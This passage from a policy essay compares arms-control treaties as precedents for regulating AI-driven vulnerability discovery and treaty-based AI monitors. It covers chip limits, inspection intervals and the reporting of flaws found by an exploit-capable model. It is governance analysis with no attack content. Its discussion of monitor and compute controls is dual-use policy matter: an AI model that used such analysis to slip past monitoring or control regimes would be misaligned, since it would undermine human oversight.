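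Even these powers did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. The members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, while Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the UN Security Council. This was mainly a failure of enforcement, because inspectors had evidence but could not punish anyone.

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both still exempt protective work. Unlike nuclear excavation, vaccines and gas masks have no substitute while someone might still attack with germs or gas. Defensive AI is more like vaccines than nuclear excavation in this respect.

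### A rule about hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 countries to control exports of weapons and of civil goods with military uses. It has no inspectors. Its members decide by consensus which items to control, and each then writes and enforces its own rules.

In 2013 they added systems for delivering and commanding "intrusion software", along with the technology for developing it. Such software gets past a computer's defenses to take data or change how a program runs. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, security companies protested. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that the definition seemed to cover ordinary protective programs that alter other software to guard it. The control on technology would also have covered exploits written to prove that a flaw exists and "automated vulnerability generators",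 a phrase that would fairly describe Mythos Preview.

For example, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's router might have needed an export license before sending the company proof of the flaw. The delay would have helped only attackers. The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and in December 2017 the members exempted work on reporting vulnerabilities and responding to intrusions. CyberScoop reports that government officials, companies and researchers broadly welcomed the change.

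The later American rule is narrower but complicated. According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, the rule leaves intrusion software itself uncontrolled and covers products "specially designed or modified" to generate, command or deliver it. The phrase "specially designed" fits AI badly. Mythos Preview's skill came from general training in coding and reasoning, so its maker could argue that it was not specially designed to write exploits. A weaker model trained only for security work might be easier to control under this rule.

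### The four side by side

The table compares the three agreements with the 1976 treaty on civil nuclear explosions.

| | Nuclear explosions | Biological | Chemical | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is permitted** | Civil explosions up to 150 kt each | Germs with a protective or other peaceful justification | Small amounts for protection, research and medicine | Exports for reporting flaws and answering intrusions |
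| **Who decides** | The country that fires, after giving notice | Each country for itself | Each country, subject to inspectors | Each country's licensing office |
| **What is counted** | Yield | Nothing fixed | Weight, vessel size and number of sites | Nothing fixed |
| **What outsiders can see** | Seismic waves, and the site of a large group | Annual reports that nobody checks | Declared sites, and others on request | What members tell each other about exports |
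| **What went wrong** | Nobody ever used the on-site inspections | A vast secret Soviet program | Syria's continued attacks | Wording that caught defenders for four years |

Inspectors could check the most when a treaty gave them something to measure. But a numerical limit works only if the danger grows with the quantity measured. A tonne of sarin is far more dangerous than a gram, but a gram of a living germ can grow into more, and an exploit can be copied without limit.

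### The closest fit for cyber defense

Wassenaar's amended rule looks like the best precedent for automated cyber defense. It covers the same tools, and it exempts particular acts, which are easier to check than a general purpose such as "protective". AI companies already do something similar. Anthropic's Defense Access tier permits responding to intrusions and checking suspected flaws, almost the same two activities that Wassenaar's members exempted in 2017.

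A regulator could build on this by letting a company use an unrestricted model to look for flaws in widely used software, provided the company reports every confirmed flaw to the maintainers within 14 days. An auditor would compare the model's records with the reports. A company that kept flaws to itself would break the rule, whatever it said about its motives. The rule would need an exception for maintainers who ask for slower reports, as some have, and a dishonest company could use that exception to hold back a few flaws.

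The strongest argument against this choice is that the biological treaty deals with the harder and more important problem. Wassenaar controls sales and transfers by exporters, whom a government can fine, but it does not restrict what an intelligence agency does with a model at home. Security researchers were satisfied in 2017, but that did not show that the controls had ever kept a tool from an attacker. The biological treaty covers what governments do inside their own laboratories, where defenders must create a threat in order to study it and any quantity is dangerous. Its record suggests that a government could run a large attack program for years while calling it defensive.

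That argument holds for agreements between rival governments. If the United States and China promised to use flaw-finding models only for defense and allowed no inspections, the Soviet germ program would be the best guide to what might follow. Wassenaar is the better precedent for rules that a government imposes on companies and their customers. Nearly all current practice is of this kind.

### The closest fit for AI monitors

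The chemical treaty seems the closest precedent for AI monitors. An agreement that banned stronger models could still let each country run a few for monitoring, at declared sites and under inspection. It could also limit the chips at each site, much as the chemical treaty limits reaction vessels, which would keep a site from secretly training a forbidden model between inspections.

If each chip performs C useful operations a second and inspectors come every T seconds, a site with n chips can do at most nCT operations between visits. To keep this below a training limit L, the treaty would need

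n < L ÷ (CT)

The limit is about 320 chips if L is 10²⁴, the threshold in the draft treaty on superintelligence, C is assumed to be 4 × 10¹⁴, and visits take place every 90 days. Monthly visits would raise the limit to about 960. A site that needed more chips for its monitoring would need more frequent visits or instruments that record what the chips do.

The main objection is that a country can test all its gas masks at a single isolated site, but a monitor has to read the records of every data center it watches. Either the monitor runs at each data center, which multiplies the sites to inspect, or the data centers send it their records, which gathers a country's secrets in one place. A limit on chips does not prevent spying, because a small model can copy a file as well as a large one.

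The 1976 nuclear treaty is more useful on this point because it let the host check a duplicate set of the observers' instruments. A monitoring agreement could borrow the chemical treaty's approach to limit how many powerful monitors a country may keep and where, and the nuclear treaty's approach to govern what a monitor may take out of a data center.
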